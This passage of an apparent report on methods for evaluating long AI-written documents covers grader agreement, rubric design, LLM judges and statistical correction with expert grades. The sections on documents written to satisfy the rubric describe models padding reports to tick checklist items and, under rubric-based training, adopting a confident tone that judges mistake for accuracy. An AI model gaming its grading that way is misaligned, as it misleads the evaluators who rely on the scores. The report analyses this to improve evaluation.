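The two studies arrive at the same figure, 71%, mostly by coincidence. GDPval gives half credit for near misses and includes weak models, whose documents are easy to reject. Lv and colleagues removed the poor reports before grading and kept the best two for each question, which makes the choice harder. They asked graders to read both reports in full and then reread them side by side, but suggested spending only 10 to 15 minutes on a pair. At 240 words a minute, 15 minutes is enough to read two 900-word reports twice. If the reports were much longer, some of the disagreement probably comes from skimming.

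Experts disagree about human writing too. In *Marking Consistency Metrics: An Update* (2018), Ofqual, England's exams regulator, compared ordinary examiners' marks with senior examiners' marks. Candidates had a 96% chance of receiving the grade implied by the senior examiners' marks in one mathematics qualification, and a 52% chance in one English language and literature qualification. Candidates can receive any of several grades, so the 52% isn't directly comparable with agreement on a choice between two reports, but the gap between subjects resembles the one between law and the arts.

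Peer review gives a closer comparison, because the verdict is yes or no. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits a 2014 experiment in which the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected roughly half of those the other accepted. Raw agreement was about 74%, compared with 71.4% for research reports, but kappa was only about 0.3 because both committees rejected most papers and so would often have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0.43 for whole-document preferences therefore doesn't suggest that the graders were unusually careless or that AI-written reports are unusually hard to judge.

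### What disagreement does to a measured difference

Suppose that one report in every pair really is better, and that each grader picks it with probability p. Two graders then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.714 when p is about 0.83. In other words, each grader slips on roughly one pair in six. If model A writes the better report on a share q of tasks, a single grader will prefer it on a share

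0.5 + (2p − 1)(q − 0.5)

of them. Here 2p − 1 is the square root of kappa, or 0.65, so slips remove about a third of the model's lead. A model that is better on 70% of tasks will win 63% of comparisons, and one that is better on every task will win only 83%.

Detecting a smaller measured difference takes more tasks. If graders never made mistakes, an evaluator would need about 47 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that the 70% model is better, using the usual 0.05 significance threshold. With one real grader per task, the number rises to about 112. Grading mistakes multiply the number of tasks needed by roughly 1/kappa, which is a factor of two at the level of agreement Lv and colleagues found for law and nearly three for the arts.

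But graders may disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose all experts agree on 43% of the pairs and split evenly on each of the other 57% because they value different things. Two graders would still agree 71.4% of the time, and all three would still agree on 57% of the pairs, just as they did when slips caused the disagreement. But if a model wins 63% of comparisons in this case, better graders would not find a larger lead, because experts really do prefer its output 63% of the time.

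Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how well any system could predict their graders' preferences. That is right if graders disagree because the two outputs are about equally good. If they disagree because graders sometimes pick the worse output by mistake, a perfect judge of quality would match the majority of three graders on about 92% of pairs, and their own system, at 66%, would fall far short of that. Real disagreement probably has both causes, and three verdicts per pair aren't enough to determine the proportions.

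### What most studies do

Few evaluations are as large as these. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) hand-coded 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 to examine how computational linguistics researchers use human graders for long-form text, including dialogue, summaries, reports and stories. Among papers that gave the numbers, the median study had three graders and 170 graded samples, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040.

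Only 9% of the papers reported statistical metrics for their human evaluation, and 46% reported agreement between graders. About half described the instructions that graders received. Mei and colleagues looked for 20 such details, and the median paper gave seven. They counted even a brief mention of a detail, so reporting is somewhat worse than these figures suggest. But researchers may also have done things that they didn't report.

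None of the 284 papers used a power analysis, which calculates before a study how many samples it needs to detect a difference of a given size. The calculation is easy for a study with 170 pairwise comparisons on separate tasks. Such a study has an 80% chance of detecting a preference of about 61% to 39%, and will usually miss one smaller than about 57% to 43%. If graders make mistakes as often as in the example above, a model has to be better on about two-thirds of tasks to produce a 61% to 39% preference. A study of this size that finds "no significant difference" between two models may therefore have missed a difference that users would notice.

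### Training, discussion and more graders

Evaluators commonly try to reduce disagreement by training graders, settling disputes, or adding graders. Training probably helps, though neither Lv nor Mei compared trained graders with untrained ones. Lv and colleagues required graders to match the researchers' verdicts on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs before starting work, and checked them with hidden test pairs throughout. The graders' agreement still had a kappa of 0.43. Mei and colleagues trained their coders for three weeks, and the coders reached 73% agreement, although many of the questions were as simple as whether a paper stated its number of graders.

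Training graders to reproduce the researchers' verdicts can also raise agreement just by teaching them the researchers' taste. Their scores would then be more consistent but worse evidence of what other experts would think. It is safer to train graders on questions with a right answer, such as whether a cited source supports a claim, without trying to change their overall preferences.

About 30% of the papers in the audit described how they resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the scores, and 17% had graders reach a consensus. Voting works badly when one grader notices something the others missed. If one of three lawyers finds an invented court case in a brief, the other two can still outvote them. Discussion would probably reveal the error, but it can also let the most senior or most stubborn grader decide a matter of taste. Graders should record their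 verdicts before they talk, because agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how reliable they were on their own.

How much extra graders help depends on why graders disagree. If each grader independently slips on one pair in six, a majority of three picks the better report 92% of the time and a majority of five does so 96% of the time. On a true toss-up, extra graders only establish more firmly that opinion is divided. Using five graders per pair would help to identify the cause, since all five would agree on 39% of pairs if the disagreement comes from slips and on 46% if it comes from toss-ups, but telling the two apart reliably would take over 300 pairs. A small study could instead show graders some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. Graders should often correct their slips on a second reading but mostly repeat choices that reflect their taste.

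### When the model knows more than the grader

Blind grading assumes that experts, at least collectively, can recognise the better document. Chandra and colleagues (2026) found limits to that assumption with *TheoPhysEval*, a set of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the final answers right, but several of these were first counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

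Errors in the reference solutions matter more as models improve. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 problems and four of the reference solutions are wrong. It will first score 45, so it will seem to have made five mistakes instead of one. A weak model that solves ten problems would lose only about one point to the same four errors. Rechecking disputed answers corrects this, but rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise the score and never lower it, so some of the answers marked right are worth rechecking too.

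In physics, someone can at least notice a problem when two final answers differ. A lawyer who reads a correct but unfamiliar argument in a brief may mark it as a mistake, and nobody will find out. The lawyer may also prefer a brief because of a confident error they can't detect. Adding graders won't fix either problem if experts in the field tend to make the same mistakes, because a majority vote only helps when graders make different ones.

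Evaluators can make such errors easier to find. Lv and colleagues let graders flag pairs outside their expertise and reassigned those pairs to someone else. GDPval's written reasons could also help if graders had to name the specific claim they objected to, so that another expert could check it against the source. This takes more time per document, but without it, a blind preference from graders who know less than the model is evidence of what they found convincing, which may not be correct.

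## Scoring against written rubrics

When an expert only picks the better of two reports, the evaluator doesn't learn which faults in the other report led to that choice. The choice also depends on standards the expert hasn't written down. A rubric puts those standards in writing before grading starts, so that a model judge or a less qualified person can apply them to every document.

### Three kinds of rubric

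Suppose a shop asks for a report on whether it should start selling electric bicycles. An evaluator might grade the report in any of these ways:

- With a checklist, the grader answers yes or no to each item and counts the yeses. Does the report estimate the size of the market? Does it name the main competitors? Does it explain the safety rules? Does it estimate costs and profits? Does it recommend a decision?
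- With a ladder, each level requires everything below it. At level 1, the report estimates the size of the market. At level 2 it also names the main competitors, at level 3 it also estimates costs and profits, and at level 4 it also works out what happens if sales disappoint.
- With a holistic scale, the grader reads the whole report and gives it one score. A 1 means that the shop couldn't use the report, a 3 that it needs substantial revision, and a 5 that it is ready to send.

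Suppose a report is excellent but never estimates the size of the market. It scores 80% on the checklist, zero on the ladder, and probably a 3 or a 4 on the holistic scale, depending on how much the grader minds the omission. A ladder suits work that fails if one part is missing, such as a laboratory procedure, while a checklist suits work whose parts are useful separately. A holistic scale depends more on the grader's taste, but it lets the grader mark down a muddled argument even if the rubric doesn't list that fault.

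### Who writes the criteria, and how to test them

Some evaluators have experts write criteria for each type of task. *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) does this for 11 tasks, including summarising lawsuits and writing clinical notes, though for some tasks it refines an existing grading protocol. The lawsuit rubric has 26 items and took experts over 10 hours to write. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 101 items for every research report. A panel of experts derived the criteria from 80 published standards, such as journals' instructions to authors, and ten experts then independently reviewed the criteria.

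A model can also write the criteria. In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 generate 44,102 criteria from the links between Wikipedia articles, about 300 for each of 144 research questions. Generating them cost $295.

A rubric needs tests of reliability and validity. To test reliability, two people independently apply the rubric to the same documents and compare their verdicts. To test validity, experts judge each document as a whole without the rubric, and the evaluator checks whether the rubric scores match their judgments. The validity test usually takes more time. For DEER, two experts judged each of 45 reports, and each expert spent an average of an hour and a half per report, for a total of 135 hours.

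### How the UK AI Security Institute grades laboratory instructions

*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes a method that the UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) developed to measure how well models can help people with scientific work. The most direct method is to compare a group attempting a task with a model's help to a group using only the internet, but such studies can take weeks. As a faster substitute, the institute asks the model for step-by-step instructions and grades those.

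In the worked example, the model has to explain how to engineer a petunia that resists a pesticide without letting the new gene spread to other plants. A model judge grades the answer on a scale from 0 to 10. It first checks whether the answer identifies the enzyme that the pesticide disables, then whether it puts the gene for a resistant version into the chloroplast genome. Plants inherit this genome from the mother, so pollen is unlikely to carry the gene elsewhere. An answer that passes both checks earns at least 1. Higher scores require details of the laboratory work and advice on what to do if the experiment fails.

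The judge moves up one level at a time, stops at the first requirement the answer doesn't meet, and returns the highest level the answer completed. The institute intends the score as a rough estimate of how likely the procedure is to succeed. It calls answers that score 5 or more "feasible" and considers anything lower to be missing an essential component.

A ladder discards a lot of information. Two answers may both score 2 because they lack the same component, even if adding it would raise one to 3 and the other to 8. In Long-Form Tasks, the judge therefore also awards partial credit using a weighted checklist. The institute puts the ladder's requirements into a single list, gives each one 1 to 4 points according to its importance and difficulty, and reports the percentage of points earned.

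The judge grades each answer ten times, and the evaluators take the median. The median removes the occasional odd result, such as credit for a detail the answer doesn't contain, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

As a final check, the institute draws five answers per task at random from those the judge called feasible, and two experts grade them. On the petunia task, experts lowered the scores of more than 70% of the answers they checked, often because the answer referred only to a generic vector (the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the plant's cells) when the rubric required a named one. The judge tended to accept this, while the experts, who kept closely to the rubric, did not. On a ladder, one unmet requirement caps the whole score, so a small disagreement can lower the score by several points.

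The experts applied the rubric rather than their own opinion, so the 70% doesn't measure how often the judge was wrong about whether the procedures would work. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes success more likely. If it doesn't, the rubric should drop the requirement; otherwise it should state that a generic vector fails. They also don't report how many answers fell below 5. The sample was small too. If the experts checked the planned five answers and lowered four, the 95% Wilson interval for the share lowered runs from 38% to 96%. The experts saw only answers that the judge had passed, so they could discover that it was too lenient but not that it was too harsh.

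Pencharz and colleagues also report that, after several rounds of revision, the judge's scores correlated strongly with expert grades. This is compatible with widespread downgrading, because a judge that gives every answer two points too many still ranks the answers perfectly. Such a judge may be good enough for a comparison claim, provided it is equally lenient with every model. But it isn't good enough for a rate claim, such as "86% of this model's answers are feasible", without a statistical correction based on human grades.

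The judge gave that 86% to OpenAI's o1-preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 61%. Both models date from 2024, and their results are now only of historical interest.

### Why experts can agree on the criteria and disagree about the report

The trouble over the vector came from a loosely worded requirement. People agree very well when requirements are precise. In DRBench Pro, one criterion is whether a report on the "roguelike" genre of video games states that the 1980 game *Rogue* was the genre's forerunner and gave it its name. Two people independently marked each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Across 3,695 judgements, kappa was 0.841 before a third person settled the disagreements. In the study by Lv and colleagues, kappa was about 0.43 for choosing the better of two whole research reports.

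As with PaperBench, the effective sample size is much smaller than the 3,695 judgements, because they all come from 12 reports. The criteria are also unusually easy to apply, since the grader only has to find a statement in the text and may not use outside knowledge. Agreement would probably be lower if the grader had to judge whether an argument is convincing.

People who agree on every criterion can still disagree about which report is better, because they can attach different importance to the criteria. DRBench Pro, for example, scored two reports on the career of Lew Grade, a British film and television producer, for breadth (how many of the main research directions a report covers) and depth (how far it follows them). Grok 4.5's report scored 54% for breadth and 30% for depth, while the report by Perplexity Sonar Deep Research scored 27% and 55%. Their overall scores were 40% and 39%.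 One expert might prefer Grok's report because it gives a broader overview, while another might want the detail in Perplexity's. They might also care about something that no criterion covers, such as the quality of the writing.

Huang and colleagues also tested how much the weighting matters. Three experts rated 72 reports as a whole, six on each of 12 questions. The researchers compared the experts' average ratings with two scores computed from the same verdicts on the same criteria. The number of satisfied criteria had a Kendall correlation of 0.508 with the experts' ratings. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so at 0.508 the count ordered about 75% of pairs as the experts did. A weighted score had a correlation of 0.751, which means it ordered about 88% of pairs as the experts did.

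The weighting works on a tree. The subject of the question is the root, ten research directions branch off from it, and each leads to more specific facts up to three links away. If x is 1 when the report satisfies a criterion and 0 when it doesn't, then the breadth score at any point with further branches is

0.6x + 0.4 × (average breadth score of the branches below it)

and the report's breadth is the average over the ten directions. Depth gives more weight to the best-developed branches, and it discounts details when the report omits the fact that connects them to the subject. The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so a report can't make up for having almost none of one with plenty of the other. With only 12 questions, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the choice of weights clearly affects the result even when nobody disputes a single verdict.

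### Whole rubrics or separate items?

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, found that breaking a rubric into small items usually made model judges less accurate, even though people agree well on narrow criteria. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, graded four sets of material that people had already scored. In the simplest method, the judge received the whole rubric in one prompt and returned one score. For school essays and answers to harmful requests, the study compared this with using a rubric that another model had split into weighted subcriteria. For biology answers and logs of models trying to order DNA through a supplier's software, it compared the simplest method with having the judge check a list of items one at a time. The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's score and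 the human score, as a percentage of the scale.

| Material | Split version | Error with whole rubric | Error with split version | Judges more accurate with whole rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Weighted subcriteria | 13.4% | 13.6% | 5 of 5 |
| Answers to harmful requests | Weighted subcriteria | 9.8% | 23.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Biology answers | List of items | 12.0% | 14.4% | 2 of 5 |
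| DNA-ordering logs | List of items | 3.8% | 8.6% | 5 of 5 |

On the biology answers, splitting helped the three smaller models and hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. There were only 48 answers, though, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

The study is weaker evidence about long reports than about the material it used, because none of its four sets consists of multi-page reports. The essays were short enough to fit, along with the rubric, within one comparison judge's limit of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words. The DNA logs can run to tens of thousands of tokens, but they record a series of actions, and the grader mainly has to find out how far the model got.

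The test of weighted subcriteria also covered only one way of splitting a rubric, in which a model broke it up and a program set the weights using synthetic examples. Human experts had graded the essays on a holistic scale from 1 to 6, so a judge given the whole rubric was using the same method they had. For the harmful requests, the human score was essentially the number of graders, out of three, who thought the model had complied, so splitting that question into nine parts was unlikely to help.

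DEER is a more relevant comparison because it uses research reports. Han and colleagues had five models judge the same 45 reports with increasingly detailed instructions, and compared the results with experts' overall ratings.

| What the judge received | Correlation with experts | Pairs ranked as the experts ranked them |
|---|---|---|
| No detailed criteria | 0.63 | 68% |
| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% |
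| Fine-grained items as well | 0.64 | 76% |
| Items plus expert guidance on the task | 0.73 | 84% |

Going from broad dimensions to fine-grained items made practically no difference, which fits RAND's finding. The improvement came from the guidance, in which an expert lists what a good report on that particular question should contain. For a question about the value iteration algorithm, for example, the guidance includes stating a certain theorem and showing that its conditions hold. The guidance is also a list of specific points, so it seems to help because it contains knowledge of the task, not because its items are fine-grained. The general items still helped somewhat, since agreement with the experts fell when Han and colleagues removed them and kept the guidance.

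These numbers also come from a small sample. The 45 reports answer 15 questions, three reports per question, which gives 45 pairs of reports on the same question. The difference between 76% and 84% is only three or four pairs per judge. A final figure above the 79% agreement between the experts themselves doesn't show that the judges are better than experts, because the researchers compared each judge with the average of two experts, which is a steadier target than either expert alone.

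ExpertLongBench also relies on fine-grained items, but most of its documents are short. On nine of the 11 tasks, the expert-written reference answers average fewer than 500 tokens (under 400 words). The longest, legal statements of fact, average 5,155 tokens. A model extracts what each document contains on each checklist item, and a judge compares this with the expert's version. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed on these comparisons with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89. This shows that the comparison step is fairly consistent between models, but two models can share a mistake, and their agreement doesn't show whether the total score matches an expert's opinion of the whole document. The reports in DRBench Pro are longer, averaging between 630 and 9,000 words depending on the system, but its experiment compared ways of weighting items, not whole rubrics with split ones.

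Breaking a general rubric into smaller pieces doesn't seem to make a judge more accurate, but adding an expert's knowledge of the particular task probably does, so the dispute is smaller than it first appears. For research reports, the evidence comes mostly from DEER's 45 documents. Scoring items separately still helps show where a model's reports fall short, even if a single score predicts the experts' verdict equally well.

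### When a model writes the rubric

If a rubric's value lies in knowledge of the task, asking a model for that knowledge is an obvious way to save money. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RubricBench* with 1,147 pairs of answers for which they already knew the human preference. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no items for each request without seeing the answers. Two people worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. On a random 100 of the pairs, the researchers varied both the rubric's author and the grader, and measured how often the grader picked the answer people preferred.

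| Grader | With human-written rubrics | With rubrics written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

When people used rubrics written by Gemini instead of by humans, their accuracy fell 31 points to 61%, while replacing the people with Gemini lowered accuracy by only 9 points. The 95% interval for the 61% is 51% to 70%, so people who used Gemini's rubrics did only slightly better than chance.

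For example, in one request a user asks how much 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good answer points out that the rate is missing and asks for it. The model-written rubric checks the calculation, so a grader who follows it carefully will pass an answer that guesses a rate of 3% and fail the better answer, which asks for the rate.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary material, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs likely to mislead, such as ones where the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident. They also kept pairs on which models had reasoned badly. Some judges without a rubric did worse than random guessing. The answers were also chat replies, code and the like, not long documents. Newer models may write better rubrics, but the seven models compared on the full set showed little sign of rapid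 progress. Human-written rubrics improved accuracy by 27 points for GPT-4o mini and by 22 points for the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro.

Generating more rubrics didn't close the gap. GPT-4o mini was right 48.0% of the time with four generated rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Model-written rubrics contained 26% to 54% of the items that people considered essential, depending on the method, and the best result came from a method that starts from broad criteria chosen by people. This suggests a compromise in which an expert names the main requirements and a model fills in the details for the expert to check. The results also count against the cheaper arrangement described earlier, in which an expensive model writes the rubric and cheap models apply it, at least when nobody reviews the rubric.

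A rubric may also favour particular models because of who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the criteria in DRBench Pro, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. Huang and colleagues therefore rebuilt a small part of the benchmark with Kimi K2.6, a model from another company. On ten questions, Claude Opus 5's lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ten questions are too few to establish favouritism, but the comparison is small enough that any evaluator with model-written criteria could run it.

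### Good work that the rubric doesn't cover

Experts' rubrics also have gaps. Pencharz and colleagues warn that an answer using a valid method missing from the rubric will get a low score, and that listing every valid method takes experts a long time. On the petunia task, an answer must use the chloroplast genome to reach even the lowest level of the ladder. A sound plan that kept the gene from spreading another way, such as by engineering a plant that produces no pollen, would presumably score zero.

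This problem gets worse as models improve, because stronger models are more likely to find methods that the experts didn't consider. Suppose model A solves 70% of tasks and uses an unlisted method in 10% of its solutions, while model B solves 90% and uses an unlisted method in 30% of its solutions. Both will score 63%, although B fails only a third as often as A.

Criteria that describe a result instead of a method reduce the problem. "The plan prevents the gene from spreading through pollen" would cover both approaches to the petunia. But the grader then has to work out whether an unfamiliar plan would succeed, which takes expertise the rubric was supposed to replace. Broad criteria therefore suit expert graders better than they suit model judges or people without the relevant training.

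Evaluators can also let graders flag good work that the rubric misses and then revise the criteria. They then have to regrade every earlier document, or different models will be graded by different standards. They also risk fitting the rubric to whichever model they graded first. To avoid this, the annotators for RubricBench wrote their criteria without seeing any answers, but a rubric written that way may have more gaps. A reasonable solution is to revise the rubric on practice documents from several models and finalize it before grading the documents used for the evaluation.

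### Documents written to satisfy the rubric

A document can also meet the criteria and still be bad. The five items on the electric-bicycle checklist concern only whether something is present, not whether it is correct, so a report with one sentence on each could score 100% even if the author had invented the size of the market.

Models produce documents of this kind without being trained to. In ExpertLongBench, their outputs contained something on more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best model had an average F1 score of only 26.8%. F1 here measures how well the content on each item matches the expert's version. In one task, summarising companies' environmental and social reporting, outputs that covered more items tended to match the experts less well. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but a checklist that records only coverage would still overrate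 documents like these.

Longer reports can also satisfy more of these criteria, since they have room for more facts and lose no points for irrelevant ones. Huang and colleagues asked seven models for reports of about 1,200 words. Qwen3.8 Max, which had been writing about 2,250 words, saw its score fall from 49% to 43%. Gemma 4 31B had been writing about 640 words, and its score rose from 32% to 34% with longer reports. But the longest reports in the main test, which averaged about 9,000 words, scored 46%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 57% with about 5,300 words. In DEER, where the items also cover the quality of the writing and reasoning, the correlation between length and score was almost exactly zero across 800 reports.

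The risk is greater when developers use rubrics in training. Zhang and colleagues describe rubrics as a growing part of reward models, which score a model's outputs as it learns. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including mentioning in passing every item likely to be on the rubric, or adopting a confident tone that the judge mistakes for accuracy. A high score on the same rubric after training is therefore poor evidence that the documents have improved.

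Keeping the criteria secret helps somewhat. In DRBench Pro, the systems see only the research question. Huang and colleagues checked 24 of the questions against 7,385 titles of Wikipedia articles behind the hidden criteria, and found that the questions revealed only eight of the titles. But a model can learn what rubrics usually contain without seeing a particular one, and a developer who tests many versions of a model on a secret rubric will gradually select versions that score well on it.

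A better test is to grade the documents with a second rubric that other experts wrote independently and that the developer has never used. If training raises the score from 60% to 90% on the original rubric but only from 60% to 65% on the new one, most of the gain is specific to the original criteria. Experts can also blindly compare documents from before and after training for the same purpose, though this usually costs more.

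## Combining a few human grades with many model grades

A model judge can score every report, but its scores may be too high throughout, as those of the UK AI Security Institute's judge seem to have been for laboratory instructions. Experts are a better guide to quality but have time to grade only a few reports. In a two-stage design, the judge scores every report, then experts grade a random subsample. The evaluator uses the differences between the experts' grades and the judge's to correct the overall result.

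*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a common practice in which evaluators collect expert grades on a convenient set of documents, check that the LLM judge agrees with the experts well enough, and then report only the judge's scores. This wastes most of the experts' work. Kim proposes estimating the expert grade instead, using the judge's scores as extra information about the documents that no expert read.

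### Correcting the judge's average

The best-known version of this correction is called prediction-powered inference. If the judge scores N documents and experts grade n of them, then

corrected mean = judge's mean on all N − (judge's mean on the n − experts' mean on the n)

The term in brackets is the judge's average error. Suppose the judge's grades average 7.4 over 200 market reports. On the 20 reports that experts also graded, the judge's grades average 7.6 and the experts' average 6.5. The judge's grades are therefore about 1.1 points too high, and the corrected mean is 7.4 − 1.1 = 6.3.

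The same calculation can start from the experts' 6.5. The judge scored their 20 reports 0.2 points higher than the full set, which suggests that the experts happened to get slightly better reports than average, so the estimate drops to 6.3. Raising all the judge's scores by the same amount doesn't change the estimate. If the judge added another point to every report, the 7.4 and the 7.6 would both rise by one and the corrected mean would still be 6.3.

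The variance of the corrected mean is

Var(y − f) × (1/n − 1/N) + Var(y)/N

where y is the expert's grade for a document and f the judge's score. If both have a standard deviation of 1.5 and they correlate at 0.8, the standard error is 0.23 and the 95% interval runs from about 5.8 to 6.8. The 20 expert grades alone would have a standard error of 0.34. The 200 raw judge scores would have one of only 0.11, giving an interval of 7.2 to 7.6, which is narrow and wrong.

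The name dates from 2023, but survey statisticians have used the method for decades. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey statistics, which combines a cheap measurement of everyone with an expensive measurement of a few.

A poor judge can make the result less precise. When y and f have equal spread and correlate at less than 0.5, their difference varies more than the expert grades do, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

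corrected mean = experts' mean + λ × (judge's mean on all N − judge's mean on the n)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 gives the experts' mean. When there are very many ungraded documents, the best λ is the covariance of y and f divided by the variance of f.

The evaluator has to estimate λ from the same few expert grades. In large samples, this version never does worse than the expert grades alone, but Mani and colleagues showed that the guarantee fails in small samples. For scores that follow a bell curve, this version helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 grades. Most judges worth using will exceed that. A more practical problem is that the usual intervals are too narrow because they treat the estimated λ as exact. Arawjo's evalstats package widens the interval to account for this and pulls λ towards 0 or 1, depending on how consistently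 resampled data favour the judge.

### Why the sample must be random and separate

The correction assumes that the judge's average error on the graded documents is a fair estimate of its error on the rest. Suppose the judge overrates reports with invented figures by 2 points and all others by 0.8, and a quarter of the reports contain invented figures, so its average error is 1.1. If experts grade only the reports that look suspicious, they may find an average error of 2, and the corrected mean will be 5.4 instead of 6.3. If the judge mainly overrates long reports, grading only short ones to save time would make the corrected mean too high.

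The graded documents used for the correction must also be separate from the ones used to tune the judge. An evaluator who rewrites the judge's prompt until its scores match the 20 expert grades will find almost no error on those 20 reports, and the corrected mean will stay near 7.4 even if the judge still overrates the other 180. Arawjo says that even informal tuning, such as looking over the disagreements and tweaking the prompt, breaks this rule. The simplest safeguard is to set aside some graded documents for tuning before anyone looks at the results.

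A related problem occurs when the human and model grades agree perfectly on a small sample, because the method then treats the judge as flawless. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary documents per model, one that the judge grades too high and one that it grades too low, each by the smallest possible amount, and disclosing this addition in the write-up.

More verdicts from the judge can't replace expert grades. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, a 2026 paper on ranking by pairwise comparison, shows that the verdicts alone aren't enough to separate a document's quality from the judge's taste in presentation. If longer reports keep winning, they may be better or the judge may like length, and the data fit both explanations equally well. According to the paper, an evaluator can test for such a preference with a few trusted grades, or remove the ambiguity by pairing different renderings of the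 same item.

### How a judge that agrees with experts can still mislead

Equal leniency cancels in a comparison of models, but a judge may be more generous to one model than to another.

Suppose two equally good models each write 200 reports. The quality of the reports has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the judge gives model A an unearned advantage of 0.4 points, perhaps because its reports are longer. If the judge's other errors are random with a standard deviation of 3, its scores correlate with true quality at only 0.45, and a standard test at the 0.05 level wrongly finds a difference between the models about 22% of the time. If the random errors shrink to 0.75, the correlation rises to 0.89 and the false-positive rate to 66%. With less noise, the test is more sensitive to any difference in the scores, including one the judge created. The bias barely affects the correlation, because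 0.4 points is small compared with the spread in quality.

Arawjo found this pattern in simulations that varied judges' bias and noise. On five-point scales, false positives peaked when common measures of agreement, including a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily, were between 0.80 and 0.90. Researchers often call this level of agreement "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement exceeded 0.99. On continuous scores, the rate kept rising with the correlation. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa meant fewer false positives, but the rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

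A noisy judge still isn't preferable, because it would also miss real differences. In practice, judges with less noise may also have less bias, which would weaken the pattern, but the evaluator can't tell from an agreement figure whether they do.

One demonstration uses 860 real essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had graded all of them, and their scores showed no significant difference between topics (p = 0.47). Arawjo averaged the scores of six judge models, which agreed with the raters on a sample of 120 essays with a kappa of 0.66. The raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random samples of graded essays, and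 it produced a false finding in 3.7% of them. Without correction, the false finding appears every time, because the raw scores don't depend on which essays people grade. He chose these topics because the raters' scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a second demonstration, which used simulated data, a new prompt improved a model's feedback by 1.5 points on a 25-point scale but also made it shorter, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The raw scores fell by 0.08 points. With 15 human-graded items for each version, the corrected estimate was a gain of 1.43 points. Agreement between the judge and the human grader was 0.83, so an evaluator who checked only agreement would have trusted the raw scores and dropped the better prompt.

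### How many human grades a judge is worth

The gain from adding a judge depends on ρ², the squared correlation between its scores and the experts' grades. Arawjo gives the effective sample size as

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

For the market reports, ρ is 0.8, so the 20 expert grades are worth 20/(1 − 0.8² × 0.9), or about 47 grades.

Based on his simulations, Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63), where the human grades were as useful as about 1.5 times as many human grades alone. He considers the judge too poor to use if ρ² is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45), because the formula then gives a gain of at most 25% and some simulations showed only 6%. The model judges in DEER had correlations of 0.63 to 0.73, or a ρ² of roughly 0.40 to 0.53.

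A small study can't estimate a judge's ρ² precisely. If 30 expert grades give a ρ² of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.65, which includes judges that Arawjo would reject and judges that would more than double the value of the human grades. This imprecision matters less for the final result, because the corrected interval will be wide if the judge is poor, than for planning how many documents experts should read.

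When two models are compared on the same tasks, the relevant correlation is between the judge's score difference between the two models on each task and the experts' score difference. A judge may be good at telling strong reports from weak ones overall but poor at telling which of two models wrote the better report on a given task. Experts also have to grade both models' reports on every task in the subsample.

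Kim turns the formula round to plan a study. To match the precision of n* expert grades, an evaluator needs

n = n*(1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ²n*/N)

With a target of 200 grades and a ρ² of 0.7, experts need to grade only 65 documents if the judge scores 2,000. Having the judge score more documents helps progressively less, because the number of expert grades, n, can never fall below n*(1 − ρ²), where n* is the target. That limit is 60 here. A weak judge barely reduces the number of documents experts must grade. For a target of 100 and a ρ² of 0.1, doubling the judge's documents from 200 to 400 lowers that number only from 95 to 92.

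A ρ² of 0.7 may be optimistic for the strongest models. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can cut the number of human grades needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. An evaluator may be able to avoid this limit by giving the judge something the model doesn't have, such as an expert's list of what a good answer contains.

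### Sending experts where the judge is weak

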